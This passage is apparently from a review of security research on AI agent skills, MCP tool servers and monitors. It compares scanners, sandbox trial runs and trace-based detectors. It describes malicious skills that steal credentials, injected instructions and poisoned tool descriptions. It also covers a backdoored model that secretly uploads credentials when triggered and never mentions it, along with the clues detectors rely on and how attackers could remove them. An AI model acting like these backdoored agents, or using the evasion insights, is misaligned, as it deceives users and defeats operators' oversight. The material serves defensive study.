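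Pinning a version means recording the hash of the reviewed package and refusing any package whose hash differs. This stops a rug pull in files the operator stores locally. Without pinning, the operator may never notice that a tool has changed. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that current MCP software gives no alert when a tool's definition changes.

Pinning doesn't help against a package that was malicious from the start, and it can't freeze anything outside the package. The owner of a remote server can change its code without changing the description. An unchanged local script can also download new code each time it runs, and running downloaded code was the most common technique in the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Pinning also requires the operator to review every security fix before accepting it.

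### Scanning code and instructions

A code scanner searches a package for suspicious patterns, such as a script that reads a password and then sends a web request. Scanners are good at finding known malware and copied attack code. But harmless skills also read access keys, install software and contact outside servers. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one.

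Accuracy also depends on the type of problem the scanner is looking for. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared a scanner's findings on MCP servers with 414 manual labels and found that 56% of the scanner's alarms were correct. Precision was 79% to 93% for problems visible in a short piece of code, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but 17% to 24% for problems that depended on what the program later did with a value.

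To find malicious instructions, a person or a language model must judge whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of scanner on 4,000 popular harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones, 3,214 of which they had generated by inserting attacks into plausible packages.

| Scanner | Uses a language model | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
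| Sentry, full mode | Yes | 80.5% | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 84.6% | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with language model | Yes | 71.4% | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | No | 78.5% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | No | 93.2% | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | No | 99.5% | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Attacks made only of instructions were harder for most scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard's recall was 99.2% on malicious code but 74.8% on malicious instructions, and for Cisco's rules the figures were 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry still caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks, so the paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its summary that even the strongest scanner collapses on them. Sentry's weakness is that it also flags nearly a quarter of popular harmless skills.

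The ranking changes on the 703 skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of these because it detected almost every skill that delivered malware through a fake prerequisite. It caught only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. Guo and colleagues ran these tests after the attacks had become public, when antivirus companies may already have added them to their lists, so VirusTotal might have done worse on the day the skills appeared.

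The same scanner can perform very differently from one test to another. Using only its rules, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 35.6% in tests by Guo and colleagues and 91% in tests by Truong-Le and colleagues. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as an alarm and got a false-alarm rate of 55%. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) measured a recall of 6.5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for a local configuration of the scanner. The tests used different samples and alarm rules, so none of these figures shows how well the scanner performs in general.

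Results for tool servers show the same trade-off. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack, and the scanner mcp-scan detected 4 of them, all of which had malicious tool descriptions. In *MalTool* (2026), VirusTotal missed nearly all the malicious tools, while two other scanners typically flagged 30% to over 50% of the harmless ones.

### A trial run in isolation

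A trial run can show whether suspicious code does harm. Liu and colleagues used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills in two registries. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, trying several inputs with a limit of 60 seconds, and recorded network traffic, file changes and the program's requests to the operating system. A fake key in the outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft, because a legitimate skill doesn't need to send it to an undocumented address.

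The trials flagged 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

The 157 confirmed cases are a lower bound. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and report that 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't activated within 60 seconds, while another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. If these shares hold for all the unconfirmed candidates, the trials missed at least about 80 attacks, and possibly more than 3,900 if every dormant trigger was malicious. The second figure is probably far too high, since a "trigger" here might be any condition that the trial didn't meet. Still, the range shows that a minute in a container without malicious behavior is weak evidence that a candidate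 is safe.

Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much a trial run adds to other evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each skill for up to five minutes, under instructions to skip dangerous steps and record what it skipped. A second set of language models then judged each skill using different combinations of evidence. The table shows the results for the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | False alarms |
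|---|---|---|
| Skill's text and code | 54 | 21 |
| The same, plus code-scan results | 28 | 3 |
| The same, plus trial run | 63 | 5 |
| The same, plus both | 68 | 5 |

The code-scan results made the models less likely to judge something malicious, perhaps because they treated a lack of serious alerts as evidence of safety. The trial run improved the results in both columns.

However, the test probably overstates how well trial runs detect malicious skills. Half of the malicious skills in the collection came from MalSkillBench, which consists mostly of generated attacks that Guo and colleagues kept only after confirming them in a sandbox run. Attacks that stay dormant in a sandbox would therefore rarely have got into the test.

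### Confirmed malice and mere vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and most are honest mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills and, according to *SkillProbe* (2026), found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Confirmed malice is far rarer. Liu and colleagues found it in 0.16% of their skills, although they looked closely only at those suspected of being malicious.

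Two other large searches support the same conclusion. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries using rules and a language model. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three marketplaces and separated hidden attacks from openly offensive tools, which security professionals may have good reason to use.

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | How malice was established |
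|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | Trial run, then two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | Two reviewers read all 620 flagged skills |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 hidden attacks | People reviewed a sample of flagged skills |
| *Technical Report* | 3,984, according to Guo and colleagues | 76 | Manual review of some flagged skills |

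The studies cover different places and times, and none checked every skill by hand, so their counts can't be turned into a reliable rate for the whole ecosystem. They show that an alarm is weak evidence of malice. In the registries, 400 of the 620 skills that *MalSkills* flagged were malicious, a precision of 65%, which is lower than on its own balanced test set. If Truong-Le and colleagues' system flagged harmless skills at the same rate as in their test, it would raise about 8,000 false alarms on the collection in which Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 attacks.

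Marketplaces also publish their own scan results. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the share of skills they report as suspicious ranges from 6% on SkillsDirectory to 46.8% on ClawHub. Differences between the scanners are a more likely cause of such a wide gap than differences between the skills.

The distinction also matters for tool servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 377 vulnerable servers in one registry but only 6 tools with suspicious descriptions. For *MalTool*, two researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 tools that a combination of scanners had flagged, and found that none was explicitly malicious.

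### The same component on different models

A code scan doesn't involve the agent, so its result is the same whichever model the agent uses. If a language model reviews the instructions, the result depends on the reviewing model, not the agent's. The result of a trial run depends on the agent's model when the attack requires that model to call a tool or follow an instruction. Malicious code that runs as soon as a tool server starts will run whichever model the agent uses.

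Schmotz and colleagues ran the same injected skills on several commercial agents. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 7% to 17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 57% to 83% of the time on Google's Gemini models. *MCPTox* (2025) placed malicious tool descriptions on real MCP servers and also found considerable differences between models, with an average success rate of 36.5%.

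Suppose a malicious instruction works in 10% of runs on one model and 70% on another. If the runs are independent, five trials will show no attack 59% of the time on the first model and 0.2% of the time on the second. An operator could therefore approve a skill after testing it on the first model, deploy it on the second, and soon lose data.

Testing only on the most vulnerable model can miss some attacks, because models are vulnerable to different ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tried several attacks on the same three models. An attack that used a long malicious description succeeded 35%, 0% and 72% of the time. Another, which relied only on a plausible tool name, succeeded 55%, 50% and 12% of the time. The third model was the most vulnerable to the long description but the least vulnerable to the name.

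The software around the model seems to matter less. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tested one type of attack with seven models in five MCP applications, and each model behaved similarly across the applications. Attackers also don't need to tailor a package to one agent. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), the same skills had harmful effects in all four agent configurations tested.

A cautious model can still help find malicious skills if it reports the actions it refuses to take. Truong-Le and colleagues count a refused action as evidence of malicious intent when they can trace it to an instruction in the skill's own files. But they used only one model in their trials, so their results don't show how many attacks another model would have revealed. An operator who wants to know what a skill will do in practice has to test it with the model that will run the agent, and test it again after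 upgrading that model, even if the skill hasn't changed.

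## Can monitoring an agent's run reveal a backdoor?

Monitoring an agent's run can reveal an attack once it changes what the tools return or which calls the agent makes. In recent tests, fairly simple classifiers detected most of these attacks, some early enough to stop the run. But much of their success depended on clues that an attacker could remove, such as unusually long tool results. Most of the tests also used malicious tool results rather than backdoors trained into a model's weights.

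### How a trace becomes data

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write the trace of a run with n steps as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the task instruction and each r, a and o is one step's reasoning, action (usually a tool call) and observation. Most classifiers need the same number of inputs for every run, but runs differ in length, so the designer of a detector has to turn this list into a fixed set of features. The table gives examples for the shop agent's theft of customer details.

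| Kind of feature | Example | What the theft might change |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Seconds between steps | An extra step, perhaps an unusual pause |
| Tool counts and order | Calls to each tool, and which tool follows which | A data-sending call right after a record lookup |
| Data flow | Text from a result that reappears in a later call | Payment details move from the record to an outgoing call |
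| Content | The wording of arguments and results | An unfamiliar address in the arguments |

Data flow can be hard to compute. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier call's result or any word of more than four characters from the result's first five words. This rule takes little compute, but it would miss a card number from the middle of a customer record. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead records the source of every argument, such as the user's prompt or a document that the agent retrieved, and whether that source is trusted. It blocks a call if the pattern in these records doesn't match known legitimate runs. The agent attaches this information to its own calls, so a backdoored model could perhaps falsify it.

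Zavrak represents the content of each call with sentence embeddings, the same kind of 384-number list that Zanbaghi and colleagues used to compare answers. Each call gets one embedding for its arguments and one for its result, or 768 numbers in total. Most of the classifiers describe a whole run by the mean and maximum of each number across all its calls, which gives 1,536 features. Including the maximum keeps a single odd call from being averaged away in a long run.

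Even a complete log may not show what a tool did. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. The script also creates an unauthorised directory, which a later clean-up step deletes. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, and the directory is gone by the end of the run. To catch such cases, Fu and colleagues check the relevant parts of the computer after every tool event against written rules, such as a rule that this directory must never exist. This method requires whoever writes the rules to know what to forbid.

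### Content matters more than the pattern of calls

Zavrak tested detectors mainly on an early release of RAS-Eval, the test collection that Fu and colleagues maintain. That release had 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, and included 605 clean sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, the attacker had changed a tool call's arguments, falsified its result, or done both.

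With metadata alone (the tool's name, a short fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its result), the AUROC was 0.640 on tasks outside the training data. Content embeddings raised it to between 0.891 and 0.917, depending on the type of neural network. Most of these networks also used the links between calls, but a plain network without them reached 0.896, so the links added little.

Tree ensembles, an older and simpler method, gave the best results. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and an ensemble combines hundreds of trees. XGBoost, one such ensemble, reached an AUROC of 0.975, and a random forest reached 0.974. At its default threshold, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of clean ones.

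Metadata did poorly because these attacks mostly changed the contents of the agent's tool calls, not which tools it called. An attack that adds a call, like the shop agent's theft, might be easier to detect from metadata.

The overall scores also mostly reflect attacks that are easier to detect, because about 82% of the attacks in RAS-Eval changed both the arguments and the results of tool calls. On one split of the data, a network using content features caught 86.9% of these attacks and 81.8% of those that changed only results, but just 36.8% of those that changed only arguments, a small sample of 57. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the embedding. This weakness matters for backdoors in a model's weights, because a backdoored model writes the arguments of its calls but doesn't control what uncompromised tools return.

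Results were also lower on ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 shorter runs with a wider range of attacks and more than 2,000 tools. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that caught 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of clean runs. Zavrak attributes the lower results to subtler attacks and to the short runs, which typically have two or three calls.

### Recognising the task instead of the attack

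Researchers often test a classifier by splitting their data at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Zavrak did this with metadata and got an AUROC of 0.898, but the same kind of network scored 0.640 when tested only on tasks that were absent from training.

The difference arises because a random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. Suppose a task about deleting alarms appears in 60 attacked sessions and 2 clean ones. The alarm tool and the usual length of its results make the task easy to recognise, so a detector can learn that alarm sessions are usually attacks. It will then be right about most of the alarm sessions in the test set without detecting anything wrong in them. This doesn't help with new tasks, which an operator's agent will often get.

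Zavrak therefore assigned each task to only one set, with 70% of tasks for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. Under this stricter test, the score for content features fell from 0.992 to 0.891, a smaller drop than the 0.258 for metadata. The exact size of the metadata drop is uncertain, since the test set had only about 16 tasks and the score varied by about 0.1 between three splits. But the drop is large enough that a high score from a random split should be given little weight unless the researchers also tested new tasks.

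### Eight models in the clean runs, one in the attacks

Even with the strict split, a detector could take another shortcut and get a good score partly by recognising how glm-4-flash writes. That model produced all the attacked RAS-Eval sessions, while the clean ones came from eight language models.

To check this, Zavrak trained a classifier to identify which clean sessions came from glm-4-flash, using metadata. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, so metadata probably doesn't identify the model. But the best detectors use content, and Zavrak acknowledges that glm-4-flash's wording could still identify it. Comparing clean and attacked sessions from glm-4-flash alone would settle the question, but the release contains too few clean ones.

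The results by type of attack suggest that this shortcut isn't the whole explanation. A detector that mainly recognised glm-4-flash would flag all of that model's sessions about equally often, whatever the attacker had changed, but the network missed nearly two thirds of the sessions in which only the arguments had changed. Some of the score may still come from recognising the model, and that part would disappear if an attacker targeted a different model.

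### Fragments hidden in tool results

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack split across four tool results. A manager agent divides a task among three others, and four of their tool calls return a genuine result with a piece of an encrypted program attached. The agents ignore the extra text and finish the task. Afterwards, a component outside the agents collects the pieces, reassembles the program and runs it. The attack fails if any piece is missing.

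The researchers ran 100 tasks with and without the compromised tools, on five models and in two tool environments. The agents queried a database in one environment and called services for weather, news and geography in the other. Of the 2,082 runs, 1,101 contained no fragments. Among the runs with fragments, the attack failed in 553 and succeeded in 428. The table shows how often it succeeded in these runs.

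| Model | Weather, news and geography | Database | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.7% | 80.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 54.0% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84.0% | 19.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 5.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.0% | 7.0% | 14.5% |

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model resisted the attack. It may simply have skipped one of the four tools.

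The main detector is a tree ensemble that scores the run so far after each step. The researchers trained it on partial runs of every length so it could work before a run was complete. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically with twelve steps left, and raised false alarms on 1.1% of the runs without fragments. Almost none of its alarms came before the first fragment.

The false-alarm rate over all safe runs was much higher, at 27.6%. Fernandez Arias and colleagues count a run as safe if the attack failed, even if it contained fragments. The two published rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those failed attacks. An operator would probably want to know about them, since a tool was still compromised. But the figures show that the detector detects fragments and doesn't predict whether the attack will succeed.

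### Length and entropy

Encrypted text makes a tool result longer and changes its mix of characters. The second effect shows up as higher entropy, which for a text is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each character. Ordinary prose has fairly low entropy because some letters are much more common than others. The encrypted fragments use an alphabet of 64 characters about equally often, which brings their entropy close to the maximum of log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character.

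The detectors relied heavily on these two clues. In a tree ensemble with ten features, the average length of the tool results accounted for about 60% of the total feature importance. Removing the length features from a random forest lowered its F1 score from 0.686 to 0.116. A tree ensemble reached an F1 of 0.886 with a different set of 22 features, which left out length but included entropy and the share of characters typical of encoded text.

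To test detection without the entropy clue, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the fragments in the saved logs as ordinary English words and retrained the detectors. They also compared detectors that used the whole run so far with detectors that used only the latest step. The table shows the share of successful attacks each detector caught, with thresholds set for about 1% false alarms on runs without fragments.

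| What the detector uses | Encrypted fragments | Fragments as English words |
|---|---|---|
| The run so far, with length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| The run so far, without length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| The latest step, with length | 100% | 77.8% |
| The latest step, without length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Although the attacker spreads the program over several agents, a detector doesn't need to combine evidence from all of them, because a single encrypted fragment stands out in the result that contains it. Evidence from earlier steps helped only when the fragments looked like English and the detector couldn't use length, and then mostly in the database environment.

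With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detectors still flagged nearly every attack on the rewritten logs, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms they raised. Without length as a cue, they flagged attacks later, typically at step 12 instead of step 7, and caught only 22.3% of them before the last fragment arrived.

The rewritten logs only approximate a stealthier attack. The agents never read the English version, so they might have reacted to it differently. The rewritten fragments still made the results about a third longer than normal, which a more careful attacker could avoid by using smaller fragments.

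An operator without examples of attacks might train a detector on clean runs alone and flag anything unusual. Fernandez Arias and colleagues tried three standard methods of this kind, and none reached an AUROC of 0.7. They think averaging over a whole run dilutes a clue that appears in only one or two steps.

### Judges that look for bad behaviour

The researchers also tested three detectors that judge whether an agent is behaving badly, without training them on this attack. Two were ordinary language models that labelled each run safe or unsafe. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 1.2% of the successful attacks. Llama 3.2 3B caught 56.3%, but only 18.6% of its alarms were right. Alarms raised at random would have been right slightly more often, since 20.6% of all runs were successful attacks.

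The third was AgentDoG, a guardrail designed to judge whole runs. It flagged 91.8% of the runs, and 20.9% of those flags were correct, which is again about what random flagging would achieve. Its accuracy was 25.9%, whereas calling every run safe would have given 79.4%.

AgentDoG did far better in its developers' own tests. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports 92.8% accuracy for the 4-billion-weight version on an early, 500-run release of ATBench. The developers say they kept ATBench out of training and that its runs use different tools from the training runs, although Fernandez Arias and colleagues describe the guardrail as trained on ATBench. However, the developers generated both datasets by the same process, so the test runs probably resembled the training runs much more than the distributed attack does.

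Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents behaving normally at every step, which leaves no bad behaviour to find. This explains why AgentDoG couldn't separate attacked runs from clean ones, but not why it flagged nearly all of them. Perhaps the log format or the presence of several agents was too unfamiliar. AgentDoG's developers also define "unsafe" differently from Fernandez Arias and colleagues. The developers trained it to look for an unsafe step by the agent, but in this attack an outside program causes the harm after the run.

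Larger judges might do better. On ATBench, GPT-5.2 was 90.0% accurate without special training, compared with 59.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The distributed-attack study used only small judges, and it tested the January 2026 version of AgentDoG, not its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026).

### New tasks, new tools and new models

The detectors for the distributed attack worked well on new tasks. The tree ensemble using the 22 content features had an F1 of 0.891 on 300 runs of new tasks, about the same as its 0.886 on familiar ones. There was less risk of the detectors memorising tasks here than in RAS-Eval, because the researchers ran every task both with and without the attack.

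Changing the tools caused much more trouble. The table compares the tree ensemble with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned to read the text of the run.

| Test | Tree ensemble: F1 | Tree ensemble: AUROC | Fine-tuned Qwen: F1 | Fine-tuned Qwen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same tools | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Trained on weather, news and geography, tested on database | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.531 | 0.886 |
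| Trained on database, tested on weather, news and geography | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.951 |

The tree ensemble caught no attacks in the database environment (F1 of 0.000), yet its AUROC was 0.864, so it still gave most attacks higher scores than most safe runs. It missed the attacks because its threshold suited the text of one environment but not the other. The fine-tuned model's threshold worked better in this direction, but that model took 4.76 hours to train, while the tree ensemble took seconds.

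With the English-word fragments, length features transferred best. In a smaller, balanced sample, a tree ensemble transferred to the database environment had an F1 of 0.829 with length features and 0.026 without them.

The study doesn't show whether any of these detectors would work on a new language model, as Sanna's six-model experiment tested, because the training data always included runs from all five models. The detectors may even have learned to associate certain models with attacks, since three of the five produced most of the successful ones. That can't be the main signal, though, because the same models also produced clean runs, which the detector rarely flagged.

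### A backdoor in the weights

In both studies, the attacker controls what passes between the agent and its tools, and the model has no backdoor. Fernandez Arias and colleagues warn that a model backdoored during fine-tuning may leave no comparable statistical trace. Such a model still has to act to do harm, so a monitor can try to detect the harmful action instead.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two backdoored Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, that did software work through typed commands. When the system date reached 2026, the models did what the user asked but also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and almost never mentioned the upload in their replies, so a user who read only the replies would rarely have noticed it.

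The monitor checks each tool call in two stages. A small classifier reads the tool's name and arguments and labels the call safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants the call. In a test on 10,007 calls, the monitor caught all 3,181 malicious ones and wrongly blocked 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but it flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

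This is the most direct evidence here that monitoring can catch a backdoor in a model's weights, but it is narrow. All the malicious calls were copies of one command, and Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows consistency, not coverage of different attacks. The upload address also contained "exfil", security jargon for stealing data. Although the address wasn't in the classifier's training data, the word may still have made the call look suspicious, and a real attacker would choose a blander name.

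The shop agent's theft would probably be harder to catch, because the call looks ordinary. The smallest judge that Pallakonda and colleagues tried let two thefts through for a similar reason. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for the same kind of cloud storage, so the malicious command resembled the task. The larger judges blocked both thefts.

The false-alarm rate is also per call. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls in a run would trigger at least one false alarm in 58% of its runs.

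The monitor doesn't use the agent's weights or activations, so an operator could attach it to an agent built on any model. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one model family, one trigger and one malicious command, so it is unknown whether the monitor would work as well with other model families.

### When the alarm comes

Zavrak's detector classifies a session after it ends, so it can't prevent a theft, but it can help establish what happened and which customers to warn.

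Fernandez Arias and colleagues' detector works during the run. Its twelve-step lead is valuable because the attacker's program can't run until the agents have finished, and the researchers assume the operator can stop the run before the fragments reach the outside component. If the program could reassemble and run itself earlier, much of that lead would disappear. The shop agent's theft leaves no such lead time because a single call completes it.

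Some monitors are designed to undo damage. The *TrajAD* detector of Liu and colleagues checks a run at fixed intervals, identifies the first bad step, and returns the agent to the point before it. It was built for mistakes such as endless loops and wrong tool arguments, not for attacks. Going back a step can restore a changed file, but it can't retrieve customer data that has already left the company.

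To prevent a theft that takes one call, the monitor has to check the call before it runs. Agent-Sentry and the monitor of Pallakonda and colleagues both do this. The latter delayed each call by about half a second on average. In the test, it sent 42.9% of calls to the slower language model, mainly because nearly a third of all calls were malicious. With almost no attacks, it would send about 16%, so the delay should be shorter in normal use.

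*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) takes a similar approach, but fixed rules select which pending actions a language model will audit and can block. The system keeps its log in an environment isolated from the agent's. Auditing fewer actions costs less, but any theft that the rules don't select goes ahead unaudited.

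## Does a detector trained on one language model work on another?

The most direct test so far suggests that a detector trained on one language model doesn't work on another. Sanna trained a separate detector on execution traces from each of six language models, and on average the detectors did no better than guessing on the other models. But the study is small, some of its published figures are inconsistent, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Detectors of ordinary mistakes in an agent's run have lost much less accuracy on a new model, so the failure may not be general.

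### Six models and 1,198 runs

Sanna ran agents on 100 tasks from AgentBench, a public test collection, with 25 tasks each in web research, data analysis, programming and multi-step reasoning. The agents used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. There were 100 clean and 100 attacked traces for each model except DeepSeek, which had 99 of each.

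Sanna used two attacks, malicious examples in the prompt and compromised tools, neither of which altered a model's weights. In the prompt attack, when a request contained a phrase such as "confidential" or "employee records", the agent read the available data files and summarized them in its answer. In the tool attack, the tools for reading files, fetching web pages and querying databases copied the data to a simulated outside server before returning the normal result. They did this only for certain file paths and database tables. The results therefore don't show how well a detector would transfer between models that had themselves been trained to steal data.

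Sanna checked by hand that the trigger and the theft both occurred in every attacked trace, so the detectors were never tested on recognising a dormant backdoor. Each attacked trace also had to differ from the clean average by more than one standard deviation on at least two features. This requirement is weak, because a typical clean trace would differ that much on about 16 of the 51 features if they followed bell curves.

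Ten of the 51 features describe timing, such as the duration of the longest step. Another 15 describe the sequence of actions, such as the number of loops, and 12 describe the actions themselves, such as how many files the agent read. The other 14 describe the flow of data, such as the ratio of input to output. For each language model, Sanna trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on 80 clean and 80 attacked traces and kept 20 of each for testing. Testing each of the six forests on all six test sets gives 36 results, 30 of them for a language model the forest wasn't trained on.

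### From 92.7% to 49.2%

The detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on the model they were trained on, ranging from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4. They averaged 49.2% on the other models. Half the traces were attacks, so random guessing would give 50%.

The best of the 30 transfers, from GPT-OSS to GPT-5.1, scored 54.0%. Both models come from OpenAI, and Sanna suggests that models from the same provider share some behavioural patterns. The sample is too small to support this, because with 40 test traces the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Also, if 30 detectors guessed independently on 40 traces each, the best would typically score about 65% by luck alone.

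The best result may have been so low because each detector gave nearly all of a new model's traces the same verdict. On a balanced test, a detector that flags everything or nothing is right exactly half the time. Such a detector might still give attacked traces higher scores than clean ones, in which case a new threshold could restore its accuracy. Something similar happened to one of Fernandez Arias and colleagues' detectors when the tools changed. Sanna lists AUROC among the study's measures but gives only accuracy for the 36 tests, so it is unclear whether the detectors could no longer separate attacked traces from clean ones or just had the wrong threshold.

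The tool attack makes the failure more surprising. The longest step in a run averaged 12.3 seconds when the tools were compromised, compared with 4.1 seconds in clean runs. If the tool causes that delay, the delay should appear whichever model makes the call, and a detector that had learned to recognise it on one model should have had some success on the others. Sanna reports only combined results for the two attacks, so we can't tell whether this happened.

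### Do unstable features explain the failure?

To explain the failure, Sanna measured how much each feature varies between models, using the coefficient of variation:

CV = σ / μ

Here μ is the feature's mean across the six models and σ is its standard deviation. For example, if steps take 1 second on three of the models and 3 seconds on the other three, μ is 2, σ is 1 and the CV is 0.5. Sanna calls a feature stable if its CV is below 0.2 and unstable if it is 0.8 or more.

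| Group | Features | Stable | In between | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sequence | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Action | 12 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Data flow | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 16 | 27 | 8 |

Sanna concludes that the timing features cause the failure because they vary most between models and dominate the detectors' decisions. The table supports the claim that, as a group, they vary most. But the two most unstable features that Sanna names, the number of mentions of sensitive data (CV 0.918) and the variation in output size (CV 0.896), aren't timing features.

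The evidence that the detectors rely mainly on timing is even weaker. Sanna identified the feature that best separated attacked from clean traces on each model, and it was a timing feature only for Grok. For GPT-5.1 and Llama it described data flow, for Claude the mix of tools, and for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek the sequence of actions. A direct test would be to remove the ten timing features, retrain the detectors and see whether they transfer better, but Sanna doesn't report one.

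The timing differences may not come from the models. Each model ran on different servers, so the delays also depended on the hardware, the network and how busy the provider was. Sanna acknowledges that the study can't separate these effects and suggests repeating it with all the models on identical machines. If the differences come from the servers, a detector could fail when a provider upgrades its hardware, even if the operator keeps using the same model.

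Some of the stable features are probably stable only because they have the same value in almost every trace. Four of them have a CV of 0.000, including the number of dependencies between steps and the share of steps that have one. Values from six different models would be unlikely to match that closely if the features varied much between traces. A feature that never changes can't help to detect an attack. Sanna notes that the stable features don't separate attacked from clean traces well enough on their own.

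### Pooling, voting and adding the model's name

Sanna then compared four ways of covering all six models.

| Strategy | Same model | Other models | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector per model | 92.7% | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| One detector trained on all six models | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Majority vote of the six separate detectors | 62.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| One detector trained on all six, with the model's name as a 52nd feature | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

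Voting does badly because only one of the six detectors was trained on the model being tested. Suppose that detector is right 92.7% of the time, the other five guess at random, and ties count as half right. The majority would then be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what Sanna found, so the other five detectors seem to do no better than guessing.

Adding the model's name as a feature lets a decision tree apply different rules to different models, such as treating a two-second delay as normal for one and suspicious for another. Sanna recommends this strategy and argues that operators with several models need it. But pooling the traces without the name was only 0.8 percentage points less accurate, or about two traces in a test set of 240. Sanna reports a significance test comparing the strategy with voting, but none comparing it with pooling. The name may add little because the other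 features, such as timing, already indicate which model produced a trace.

To use this strategy, an operator must know which model produced each trace and have labelled traces from that model. An operator who meets both conditions could instead use a detector trained only on that model's traces, and those detectors averaged 92.7%. The combined detector is easier to maintain than six separate ones, but these results don't show that it is more accurate.

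Sanna also describes the combined detector as a 41.4-point improvement on the 49.2% that separate detectors achieved on other models. This compares a detector trained on all six models with detectors tested on models outside their training data. None of the remedies was tested on a new model. In the pooled strategies, the "same model" and "other models" columns are identical because every model in the test was also in the training data.

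The existing traces are enough for a proper test, which would train a detector on five models and try it on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. Without that test, the 89.8% and 90.6% figures apply only to models for which the operator already has attacked examples. Sanna accepts that the version with model names can't protect a new model until traces from it have been collected, and recommends collecting at least 100. For operators who often add models, Sanna suggests pooling and says it needs little retraining, but the experiments don't measure how much.

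### Figures that don't fit together

Several of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. The table shows precision and recall for the detector that uses the model's name. The last column shows the accuracy they imply when half the traces are attacks.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.0% | 79.6% | 81.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.0% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
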